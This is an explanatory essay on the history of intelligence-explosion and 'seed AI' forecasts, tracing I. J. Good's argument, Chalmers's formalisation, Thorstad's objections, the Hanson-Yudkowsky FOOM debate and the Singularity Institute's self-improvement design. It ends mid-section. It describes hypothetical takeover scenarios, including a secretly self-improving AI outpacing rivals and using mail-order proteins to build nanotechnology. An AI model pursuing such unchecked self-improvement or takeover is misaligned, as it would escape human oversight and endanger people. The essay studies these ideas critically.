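# Seed AI, recursive self-improvement and "FOOM" in AI risk writing of the 2000s

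## What the early writers claimed

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which in turn design better ones. The name comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing and who published the idea in 1965. Over the next four decades, a small group of writers turned it into a forecast that a single program, once it reached roughly human ability, would improve its own design so quickly that it would far surpass any person within days or even hours. The fullest record of the forecast, and of the case against it, is *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), by Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which contains more than 700 pages of blog posts, comments and transcript.

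Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, was the forecast's main advocate. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he had helped found in 2000 that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used "Singularity" for the point at which he could no longer picture the future because minds smarter than his would be shaping it. Others applied the word to accelerating technology in general. In 2011 Yudkowsky told an audience that if he and his colleagues had foreseen this, they would have called themselves the "Good Institute". Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote alongside Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning.

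| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1959 | Good suggests, in a research lecture for IBM, that a good enough machine could design a better one |
| 1965 | Good's "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" introduces the term "intelligence explosion" |
| 1993 | Vinge's essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" |
| 1996 | Yudkowsky, still a teenager, writes "Staring into the Singularity" |
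| 2000 | Founding of the Singularity Institute |
| 2001 | The institute posts a long design for a self-improving program, a "seed AI" |
| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate on Overcoming Bias, briefly in June and at length from November |
| 2011 | The two debate again in front of an audience |
| 2013 | The institute publishes the debate as a free book |

### The debate of 2008

In June 2008 Hanson argued on the blog that the rate of growth had jumped suddenly four times, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and that the next jump could leave the world economy doubling every week to every month. Yudkowsky thought these jumps were the wrong comparison for a machine that rewrites itself. He posted a partial explanation on 23 June, and Hanson replied at once.

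They returned to it on 12 November. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its own tools to improve its tools and plans to keep doing so in private until it can "take over the world". He asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. The exchange ran until the middle of December, with further argument in the comments. The three main parts of the book contain 55 posts, nearly all from those five weeks. Carl Shulman wrote two guest posts, both on whole brain emulation (the simulation of a particular human brain on a computer), and the economist James Miller wrote one. Hanson, who calls such a simulation an "em", expected ems to arrive before anyone managed to write an AI by hand.

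The rematch took place at Jane Street Capital, a New York trading firm, in June 2011. Dai and Crowley's wiki page, also titled *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, gives the date as Wednesday 30 June, but that Wednesday was the 29th, the date on the book's transcript. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate more of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. The clearest change was that twenty fewer people favored either speaker. Hanson made little of his win, remarking that contrarians usually win such debates.

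The book added a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report in which Yudkowsky tried to make his case in more economic terms. Econlib (2013), an economics site, announced the free edition that September. People who think about advanced AI still regard the debate highly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay by someone who read the posts as they came out, compares the debate's status among transhumanists to that of the Lincoln-Douglas debates.

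### A few days, a week, two years

Hanson began with what he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that one hand-written AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky's immediate objection was only that Hanson gave him too much credit, since the idea was Good's. Two weeks later, he described a fast, local jump as something "we are likely to see", so Hanson's guess may have been low.

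Hanson then asked for the argument, and when none came he wrote one on Yudkowsky's behalf, in a post titled "AI Go Foom". (The book dates it 10 November, which must be a misprint, because it quotes another post from the 18th.) The argument goes roughly as follows. A machine can rewrite all of its source code and redesign its hardware, while people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. A mind that works on improving itself grows faster the smarter it gets and the more of itself it can usefully change. A system with a higher growth rate eventually overtakes one with a lower rate, wherever each started. So if the advantage is large enough, a single computer could go "in a few days from less than human intelligence to so smart" that it could take over the world. Hanson ended with "QED" and asked whether his version was close enough to be worth answering.

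In a reply he described as rushed, Yudkowsky started with any reasonable curves fitted to the history of evolution and human invention. He argued that if the thing being improved is also doing the improving, the new curve will be flat if the system is below some threshold and explosive if it is above it.

On 30 November Hanson gave another version of the scenario. A stupid AI makes itself smarter, slowly and quietly at first and then very fast, and goes "from much stupider to much smarter than humans in less than a week". He found this speed the hardest part to believe. Capability would double in an hour or so, which would be far out of line with every earlier trend and would leave rival teams no time to react.

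Yudkowsky's own definition came the next day. By "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". By "FOOM" he meant a machine "way the hell smarter than anything else around", able to produce in a short time technology that would take people decades. He was careful to say that Hanson's story of a primitive AI turning itself into a sophisticated one was "just one entry in the bestiary, albeit a major one", and on 3 December Yudkowsky listed three paths that his analysis allowed:

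- Programmers with only partial insight build a mind that is dumber than they are but much quicker. It climbs to the level of a very smart human, comes to understand intelligence for itself, and then takes off. This was his nightmare case.
- Programmers push a mind up to average human ability by their own efforts, fairly smoothly, because it cannot improve itself. He thought this less likely and said it would count somewhat against him.
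- Programmers with deep insight build a mind that can modify itself with provable precision. He saw no other way to get an AI whose goals would stay good for people.

He also described outcomes he did not expect, which makes his forecast easier to test than most. He predicted that a self-improving AI would not climb from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. He also predicted that programmers would not be able to push a machine well past human level while its ability kept growing smoothly, without ever exploding. And he ruled out what he took to be Hanson's expectation, that a large population of specialized AIs would trade skills and grow together.

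The timescale varied in Hanson's later versions of the claim, which have the AI taking over after "a few weeks" (7 December), "roughly a week" (10 December) and, in 2013, perhaps "a weekend". He also tried to quantify the jump as more than twenty orders of magnitude in capability, or sixty doublings, which over one week means a doubling about every three hours. Yudkowsky said that didn't sound right. He pictured humans spending some number of years bringing the AI to a critical point, followed by a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before it had molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom), and more after that. On 11 December Yudkowsky wrote that the core argument "does not require one-week speed" and would hold equally well if the rise took two years.

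Most of the specific short figures therefore come from the critic. Yudkowsky did not disown them, and he used the word "hours" himself, but he defended a range. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* probably summarizes it most fairly as "between a few hours and a few years", depending on where one starts the clock, and in any case less than decades. Readers who took his side tended to leave the number out. LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper*, a draft that members of the blog's successor site began after the debate, describes the first general AI going far beyond human level "on a very fast timescale" but gives no figure.

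### The vocabulary

A hard takeoff is a rise in AI ability from about human level to far beyond it that is too fast for people to respond to. Writers of the 2000s usually had hours to weeks in mind. A soft takeoff is the same rise spread over years or decades. In a local takeoff, one system or team pulls away from everyone else, rather than the whole economy speeding up together. In the debate, FOOM meant a takeoff that was both hard and confined to one system.

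The earliest use of "foom" in the debate seems to be the title of Hanson's post, and he did not explain it. The word imitates the sound of something going up all at once, and it baffled newcomers. In July 2011, on the discussion page of Dai's earlier version of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a reader complained that everyone used the word as if its meaning were obvious. The reader assumed it was an acronym, but another user replied that it was only shorthand for a hard-takeoff intelligence explosion.

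Recursive self-improvement is improvement that also raises a system's ability to make further improvements. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can process its own source code, but Yudkowsky pointed out that it gets one boost in speed, perhaps 50%, and never improves again. A seed AI, by contrast, would be a program that starts well below human ability but can understand its own design and keep improving it.

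Yudkowsky measured minds by what he called optimization power, the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possible designs or futures. In his example, a car's parts arranged at random would almost never form something a person can travel in, so a process that reliably produces cars must have a lot of optimization power. He attributed this power to both natural selection and human thought. Hanson preferred the terms of growth economics, where the central quantity is the returns to research, meaning how much capability rises for a given rise in research effort. Hardware overhang refers to existing computing power that a better program could use at once. Yudkowsky's example was the mass of poorly defended computers on the internet.

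Long before the forecasters described this scenario, fiction had similar stories in which a machine suddenly becomes a mind, outgrows its makers and takes charge. Hanson noticed the likeness to fiction, and in 2011 he compared Yudkowsky's picture of "a brain in a box in a basement" to the Bond villain on a private island, secretly inventing what the rest of the world cannot.

### Six claims

The forecast sounds like a single idea, but it joins six claims, and some of them can fail while others stand.

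1. A machine can improve the thing that does the improving. People invented writing and science, but they still think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI could change the equivalent of the brain.
2. The feedback runs away. Each improvement helps enough with the next that progress speeds up instead of petering out.
3. This begins near human level. Yudkowsky expected the real explosion once the AI could do AI research as people do it, though a cascade might start lower down.
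4. It takes days or hours.
5. It stays inside one system. The gains do not leak out to rival projects or spread through the economy as they come.
6. That system then outmatches everyone. Yudkowsky's usual route went through proteins that the AI would order by mail and use to build nanotechnology. Hanson doubted that "a few mail-order proteins" would be enough for the job.

Hanson accepted much of this. He granted that being able to redesign one's own mind would be new, and he expected growth after the next great transition to be startlingly fast by present standards. He doubted the second and fourth claims because he found Yudkowsky's growth mathematics unpersuasive and a takeoff within a week very hard to believe. But on 7 December he wrote that "the real sticking point" seemed to be the fifth claim, that one project could get so far ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky had already singled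 him out for objecting to that claim, since most critics of the scenario objected to its speed.

Speed and locality are hard to separate, though, because the forecast of a local takeoff depends more on secrecy if the takeoff is slower. When Yudkowsky allowed that a takeoff might last two years, Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

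## Good's argument that machines would design better machines

Yudkowsky told Hanson that the idea of a runaway machine was Good's, and people who write about it still go back to the same three sentences. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in what amounts to five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
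2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The passage does not mention that the better machines would design better ones in turn, but Good plainly meant this, since he wrote in his introduction that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones. The proviso in the last step is odd because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine by asking it, but a machine that answers such a question honestly is already fairly well under control. He did not explain how to get such a machine.

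His definition also requires the machine to outclass every human being before any explosion begins. Good thought ordinary intelligence was not far below that level. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good thought the remark showed that highly intelligent people can overlook the explosion. He argued that if anyone could build a machine with ordinary abilities, a machine at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent.

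Good gave no reason for the factor of two, though it fits two other guesses in the paper. He guessed that most of the struggle would lie in building a machine as intelligent as an ape, and that money could make up for poor design, so that a carelessly designed machine with ten trillion components might do as well as a well-designed one with a billion. He expected the hardest work to come first, which may be why he never considered that later steps might be harder than earlier ones.

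### The version of 1959

Good had held this view for some time. Beside the famous passage, he cited three of his own earlier pieces, the oldest a 1951 book review. In another, an IBM research report titled *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is "good enough", people can use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" will "clearly" follow. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work.

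According to Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced the original sources of many old AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Good wrote in the same report that "a really useful artificial brain" would probably be built within a century. If so, he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a date between 1972 and 1989, counting from 1959. He also wrote that the machine that set off the explosion might cost $100 million.

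Good's 1959 version of the argument required only a machine that was good enough at design, and he did not say how it had to compare with people. In his 1965 version, the machine must first surpass everyone at everything. Skill at design then follows from the definition, but the argument applies only once such a machine exists. The 1959 version is closer to the seed AI described in the 2000s, a program that is good at improving programs and perhaps at little else.

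Good also softened his warning. In the report he wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. In 1965 he asked only for docility. Instead of extermination, he raised the possibility that the human race would become "redundant", and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good still had some doubt about the outcome. He took another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world and valued the machine at a million times that, or one "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain".

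### What the 1965 paper leaves out

Good discusses the intelligence explosion in only a few sentences near the start of the paper and one more in the conclusions. Nearly everything in between is about the brain, which he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to imitate. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that fire together for about half a second. Good added smaller groups, called subassemblies, which typically stay active for about ten seconds after an assembly breaks up and help determine which assembly fires next. He also argued that the brain saves much space by storing meanings rather than exact wordings, so the machine would have to work with meanings too. He pictured a very large artificial neural network, perhaps with tiny radio sets in place of nerve fibers, which people would teach much as they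 teach a child, by reinforcing what it got right. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Muehlhauser records that by 1970 Good had settled on 1994, give or take ten years. Good was wrong about the date, but his guess that the machine would be a neural network that learns by reinforcement and is good with language has held up well.

The paper contains much less of the later forecast than its reputation suggests. Good gave dates only for the arrival of the first ultraintelligent machine, and no figure for how long later developments would take. His one word about the pace of self-improvement, "gradually", suggests a slow process. Discussing a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its own replacement, he answered that such a machine "could gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment".

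New equipment means hardware. The paper never describes a program that reads and rewrites its own code, although the network does learn by adjusting the strength of its connections. It also doesn't describe one machine overtaking the world while its rivals do nothing. Good mostly wrote about machines in the plural. He thought they would create social problems and might also solve them, and that people would fear them, respect them and "perhaps even" love them. The paper supports the first two of the forecast's six claims, self-improvement and runaway feedback, but later writers had to find their own arguments for the other four.

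### The first step and the ones after it

Even the first two claims need more support than Good gave them. If an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, it is a better designer than any person, but it might still be unable to design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasoned that such a machine can design a machine better than any that people can design. If people designed it, it is itself one of the machines that people can design, so it can design one better than itself.

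Good's argument works if the people who designed the machine understood what made it intelligent. Parents sometimes have children cleverer than themselves without learning how to make the next child cleverer still. Chalmers therefore asked whether the first human-level AI would come from an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, and he thought whole brain emulation wasn't either, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible. Good's plan to imitate the brain falls somewhere in between, because he meant to borrow the brain's principles without copying any particular brain.

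For the steps after the first, Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument:

1. If there is ever a machine more intelligent than any human, there is a first one. Let δ be the ratio of its intelligence to that of its maker.
2. Each machine in the series will create another that is more intelligent by at least the same ratio, unless something prevents it.
3. Enough such steps add up to superintelligence, which Chalmers placed at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.
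4. So once a machine passes human level, superintelligence will follow unless something prevents it.

The words "unless something prevents it" correct a slip in Good's argument, which went from what a machine *could* design to what *would* happen. Chalmers listed things that might prevent an explosion, including disasters, a ban, and machines deciding that creating a successor is not in their interest. He thought the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen was a lack of motivation, or a contrary one.

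The argument depends mostly on the second premise. To support it, Chalmers needed what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the machine that began the series. In Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Good's steps 1 to 3 are true of both series, although only the one with constant 10% gains leads to an intelligence explosion.

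Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles. He also admitted that the thesis depends on how intelligence is measured, since a series that satisfies it on one scale will almost certainly fail to on some other, such as a logarithmic one. In defending the thesis, he said he expected a 10% gain in ability to bring so many breakthroughs that the next gain would be well over 10%. As evidence, he suggested that Alan Turing's ability as a designer was only a little above the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. Even if returns did diminish, he thought that a limited rise in intelligence together with a large rise in speed would still produce some of the same effects.

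Two years later Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on the article. He was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he had named as perhaps the most promising place to attack.

### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts only the growth in machine intelligence that Good's argument predicts. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level.

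Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but each unit of research effort achieved about an eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that this decline in productivity comes from the problems themselves, so it will continue even if machines do the research. Over many rounds of self-improvement, even a slow decline would compound into a large one.

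He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's running time is eliminated and the rest cannot be reduced, the program runs only ten times faster. Experiments may be such a bottleneck. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make progress by choosing hypotheses and testing them. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses but could not shorten the tests. An agent that always picked the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, and in 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. Luuk built the fixed testing time into the model, so the result mostly illustrates the assumption. Still, the model separates thinking of a better machine from finding out whether it works, which Good treated as one step. Luuk accepts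 that the delay matters much less in purely digital work, and a good deal of AI design is digital.

Thorstad makes two objections to Chalmers's example of Turing. First, Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so his case cannot show that returns stay high over a long series of improvements. Second, the example conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. Chalmers had a partial defense against the second objection, because he had shown that the argument also works for a narrower ability, such as programming, as long as more of that ability brings a proportionate increase in the power to create systems that have it. But Turing's example does not support that version of the argument, because his machines could not design anything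 and the difference between him and an average person at designing computers was surely not small.

Thorstad is right that nobody had shown that proportionate gains would continue, including I. J. Good, despite his word "unquestionably". It is less clear that Thorstad has shown they would stop. The claim he disputes is also stronger than Good's. He takes the singularity hypothesis to require accelerating growth until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, while Good said only that machines would leave human intelligence far behind and did not specify a rate.

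Chalmers had already limited his claim. The proportionality thesis needs to hold only for one type of system, and only for as many generations as superintelligence takes. He suggested a hundred as a possible limit. The gains can also shrink slightly without preventing superintelligence. Suppose the first gain is 10% and each later gain is 98% as large as the one before. The series still passes a hundredfold, though it takes 144 generations instead of 49. If each gain is 97% as large as the last, the series levels off at about 26 times the starting point. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink, which neither philosopher had any way to measure.

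The best reply to Thorstad is that his evidence measures how much a fixed amount of research achieves, whereas in Good's scenario the amount of research grows, because every new machine is also a new and better researcher. Thorstad is explicit about what he measures, and he accepts that machines might be more intelligent researchers than people, learn faster and remember more. In the chip industry, research productivity fell eighteenfold, but the doublings continued because the industry kept adding people and money. Thorstad calls that unsustainable, and he is probably right about an industry that depends on human researchers. Good's machines would have to supply the extra effort themselves, and there would be an explosion only if they supplied it faster than the problems got harder.

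## The seed AI design of the Singularity Institute

Good never explained how a machine would improve itself, except by acquiring new equipment. Between 1998 and 2002 Yudkowsky tried to work this out in detail. His answer was the seed AI, a term the LessWrong wiki entry *Seed AI* credits to him. He was using it by September 1998, in an argument with Hanson on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for technologies that might remake human beings.

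Hanson had asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of easy, large improvements to its own design, when human progress comes mostly from many small ones. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to Superhuman*, replied that a seed AI would develop in "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". A gain in intelligence might or might not make the AI efficient enough to keep going, so he expected it to improve rapidly, get stuck, and stay stuck until people gave it more computing power or better code. He guessed that the first bottleneck would come somewhere below human intelligence, and that getting past it would depend on the AI's grasp of architecture. His stated grounds were "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work", but the design existed only on paper, so he was arguing from his intuitions about it.

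### From an industry to a small team

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described how a seed AI could be built. He thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, so volunteers would write the core as open-source software, as they had written Linux, and an industry would grow around it. Companies would pay for AI as an unobtrusive programming tool, at first an intelligent debugger, because he considered source code the "ancestral savannah" of machine intelligence. A nonprofit with one or two developers, and later a couple of dozen staff, would coordinate the effort and eventually run the finished program on rented supercomputers.

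The target date was 2010, "with 2005 being preferable". Yudkowsky set this deadline because he expected weapons based on nanotechnology to destroy humanity unless a smarter-than-human AI arrived first. He stated that it was not the most likely date, and in 1999 his most realistic estimate for a seed AI surpassing people was 2020.

In May, Yudkowsky (2000) announced his new design document in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Its official purpose, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". About five weeks later, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete. Because he understood the problem better, he now thought that a private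 team might build a seed AI in three stages, without an industry behind it.

The Institute's forecast also changed. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes its 2001 guess that its final AI would surpass humans "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The Institute called this only a guess and said it depended heavily on funding. In about two years, the deadline had become the expected date, based on a theory and no working program. The Institute started developing Flare, a programming language for the AI, in July 2001 and canceled it in 2003.

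Yudkowsky has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happens to have his name. He published his fullest account of the seed AI design in 2002, so this request does not cover it.

### How to build one

The Institute's main design document of 2001 was *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, a mailing-list message from that August, described the order of work, which went roughly like this:

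1. Programmers write the parts of a mind by hand and get them to produce a single "choreographed" thought. The machinery is general, but the programmers decide in advance what the thought will be and debug until it comes out.
2. The AI begins to form its own concepts. The programmers might write a symbol for "three billiard balls", then delete it and put the AI in a simulated world where forming it again would be obvious and useful. Getting it to form "number" unaided would be extremely difficult.
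3. The AI combines concepts into thoughts, and thoughts into deliberation. Somewhere around here it could learn tic-tac-toe. In the background, simple rules improve other rules without understanding them, as they did in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote before he turned to other work.
4. The AI uses its general intelligence to understand its own design, and rewrites itself from Flare into machine code of its own making. The programmers must have the structure of its goals complete by this point.
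5. The programmers become teachers. They bring its skills up to human level, especially skill at design, or give it more hardware, until it goes past them.

He expected the last step to go faster than the others, even if it took more human effort in total.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) divided the mind into five levels, each built on the one below: code, sensory modalities (systems like vision that find patterns in raw data), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A seed AI would have these same levels.

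The AI's understanding of itself would improve in stages. At first, it would handle its own code about as well as an optimizing compiler does, making the code run faster without understanding its purpose. Later it would recognize when two pieces of code with different structures do the same job. It could then take a simple measure of usefulness, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind, trace it to the algorithm responsible and try out a replacement. Eventually it would understand how an abstract idea of intelligence connects to its own thinking, and how that thinking connects to its source code and stored data. It could then invent a new mental process and integrate it with the rest of its mind. Yudkowsky cautioned that the ability to invent a process does not guarantee that the process will be any good.

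### The weak start and the handover

A seed AI starts far below human level because it cannot help build itself until it has some intelligence. Yudkowsky called this a chicken-and-egg limit. General intelligence appears only once the parts work together, and even then the AI is at first too stupid to follow a complicated design, including its own. It therefore has to work on small pieces with clear measures of success that the programmers supply. This work is still useful because the AI, unlike people, never gets bored with small pieces. But Yudkowsky insisted that self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI", because somebody had to build a general intelligence before there was anything to improve.

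For most of the project, the programmers would do nearly all of the improving. The wiki's definition, in which a seed AI rewrites its own source code "without human intervention", describes only the end of the process. Even in the last phase that Yudkowsky described in detail, the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, and the programmers are better at it. After that, the AI would match the programmers and then surpass them. The handover would be complete once making every improvement it could see had made the AI smart enough to see new ones.

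Yudkowsky admitted that he had no idea where that point was or how fast progress would be beyond it. In the 2001 message, he guessed that it would come after the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but well before it equaled a human. For safety, he wanted programmers to assume that it could come at any stage. In *Creating Friendly AI* (June 2001), he therefore required that the AI's goals survive drastic changes to its design and that the first version contain no unrecoverable mistakes.

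He thought the AI could overtake its makers because minds in general might have several advantages over human ones:

- **A sense for code.** Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter. An AI with a built-in sense for code, as people have for shapes and colors, might program better than a human while still being duller overall.
- **Speed.** Neurons fire about 200 times a second at most, while a computer chip of 2002 could carry out billions of simple steps one after another.
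- **Access to its own workings.** People can think about their thoughts, but they can't watch or adjust the way they form a memory or direct their attention.
- **More hardware.** Over five million years of human evolution, the front of the brain grew about sixfold relative to other primates. With computing power doubling every 18 months, chips covered the same ground in 3.9 years.
- **Pooling.** AIs could share memories and skills directly, or one AI could take all the hardware. Six people have a fair advantage over one person, he wrote, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

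These are mostly facts about computers, and he warned that the strengths of ordinary software might not carry over to a real AI. He was right, since language models make arithmetic mistakes that no calculator makes, although both run on the same sort of chip.

### The bet on architecture

People often summarize the Institute's approach as a bet that a few deep insights would be enough to produce a mind, which fits Yudkowsky's later statements better than his writing at the time. His 1999 plan called for a tremendous amount of original design. In 2002 he blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle behind intelligence, and argued that a mind needs many specialized parts that depend on each other. By the 2011 debate, in a passage that Garfinkel quotes, he was imagining a team much like those of the day that finds "some new deep insights", combines them with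 published ones and goes down to the basement to build an AI that can reprogram itself.

Yudkowsky came to think that less design was necessary, but throughout he expected the design of the mind to matter most and its knowledge to matter much less. Hanson made two arguments against this view.

Hanson first disputed Yudkowsky's opinion of Lenat. In November 2008 Yudkowsky had praised Eurisko as perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and added that Lenat had since been "wasting his life on Cyc", an attempt to write down common sense by hand as a huge collection of statements that a computer could reason with. In a post of 1 December called "I Heart Cyc", Hanson pointed out that Lenat had moved to Cyc because his work on Eurisko had convinced him that architecture was overrated. Lenat thought AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, so someone had to type in knowledge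 until they knew enough to read and ask questions for themselves. Hanson thought anyone who admired Eurisko that much should take Lenat's conclusion seriously. If architecture was overrated, an intelligence explosion that depended on better architecture was less likely.

Cyc had so small a fraction of common sense that Hanson saw little cause for optimism about human-level AI any time soon.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Cyc had almost no knowledge at all. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue, the chess computer, would play exactly as before. Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple logic, but its statements about Paris or hamburgers would turn out to refer to nothing. He added that nobody can teach chimpanzees that Paris is the capital of France, although their brains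 are far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson replied that the test was unfair, because swapping every word a person spoke or heard for a random one would ruin that person's conversation too. He also said that computers already did many things chimpanzees can't, and that answering encyclopedia questions might be the best weak ability to start from, though he thought nobody knew.

Hanson made the other attack in a February 2010 post about cities. He cited an estimate that the land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how the city is organized. Nobody understands at a deep level why it works so well. Hanson imagined some very clever people discovering a mathematical theory of cities. They could design a far better city, everyone would move there, and the founders could spend the profits on better theories and eventually a war machine. Hanson wrote that nobody worries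 about this because a good city comes from "getting lots of details right". He thought the same was true of minds, whose parts depend on each other so intricately that nobody ever knows enough to redesign the whole thing at once.

Yudkowsky had agreed with the premise since 2002, when he described the mind as a system of interdependent parts, but he drew a different conclusion from it. Evolution can hardly ever make two changes that help only in combination, while a designer who plans ahead can make a dozen such changes together. Yudkowsky counted the improvements that evolution could not reach among the probable advantages of other minds over the human one. This is a reasonable argument that a better design could exist, but Hanson doubted whether anyone would know enough to find it.

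In 2011, in another passage that Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky argued that a mind missing a little of the human architecture cannot compete with people at all. His example was again chimpanzees, which share most of that architecture but do not outdo people in any science by knowing more about the subject. This is good evidence that knowledge is useless to a mind that can't absorb it, but much weaker evidence that knowledge matters little to a mind that can. By Yudkowsky's own account in 2002, human culture grew entirely with "essentially constant brainware", so people got from stone tools to computers by adding content.

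### What researchers built instead

In his plan, Yudkowsky denied that AI was a matter of "a few simple principles and a lot of knowledge", or of a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. The systems that succeeded come close to being a few simple principles combined with a lot of knowledge and a lot of hardware. A large language model is a neural network with a fairly uniform structure. Its developers did not write a module for concepts or plan its first thought. Training on an enormous amount of text adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, which hold nearly everything it can do.

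Garfinkel concludes that Hanson's side of the argument fits this history better, since data and computing power have been central to progress, though he adds that Hanson wasn't picturing anything like deep learning either. That seems right, though Yudkowsky deserves some credit on Cyc. Typing in facts by hand did not work, and language models learned facts in a way that would pass his test for fake knowledge. A model receives words as arbitrary numbers. If its developers shuffled those numbers before training, the finished model would be just as good, because its knowledge lies in the relations among words, not in their labels. Architecture also mattered. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, made it practical to learn from so much text. But it was an insight into how to absorb content, which developers still needed to have.

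Hanson's city analogy has held up less neatly. Much of the progress in AI has come from getting many details right, as he said it would. But developers often train a major new model from random weights, which is more like building a new city than renovating the old one. They can do this without understanding how a mind works because training determines most of the details.

Yudkowsky correctly predicted that AI would be useful early on as a programming tool and would get good at code before it matched people in general. Language models learned to program from the vast amount of code that people had already written, and training was easier because programs can be tested automatically. Nobody built the special sense for code that he had expected to produce this skill.

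Language models also improve differently from the way the seed AI plan described. A seed AI would be able to understand its own mind by reading its source code. A language model can read the program that trains it, but that program contains few of its abilities. Those are in its weights, which are very hard for anyone to interpret, including the model. Most improvement comes from research teams training the next model, with growing help from AI agents.

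### Programs that do rewrite themselves

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) called self-improving software a dream of computer scientists since the field began. In 2025, several groups built systems that improved themselves to some extent.

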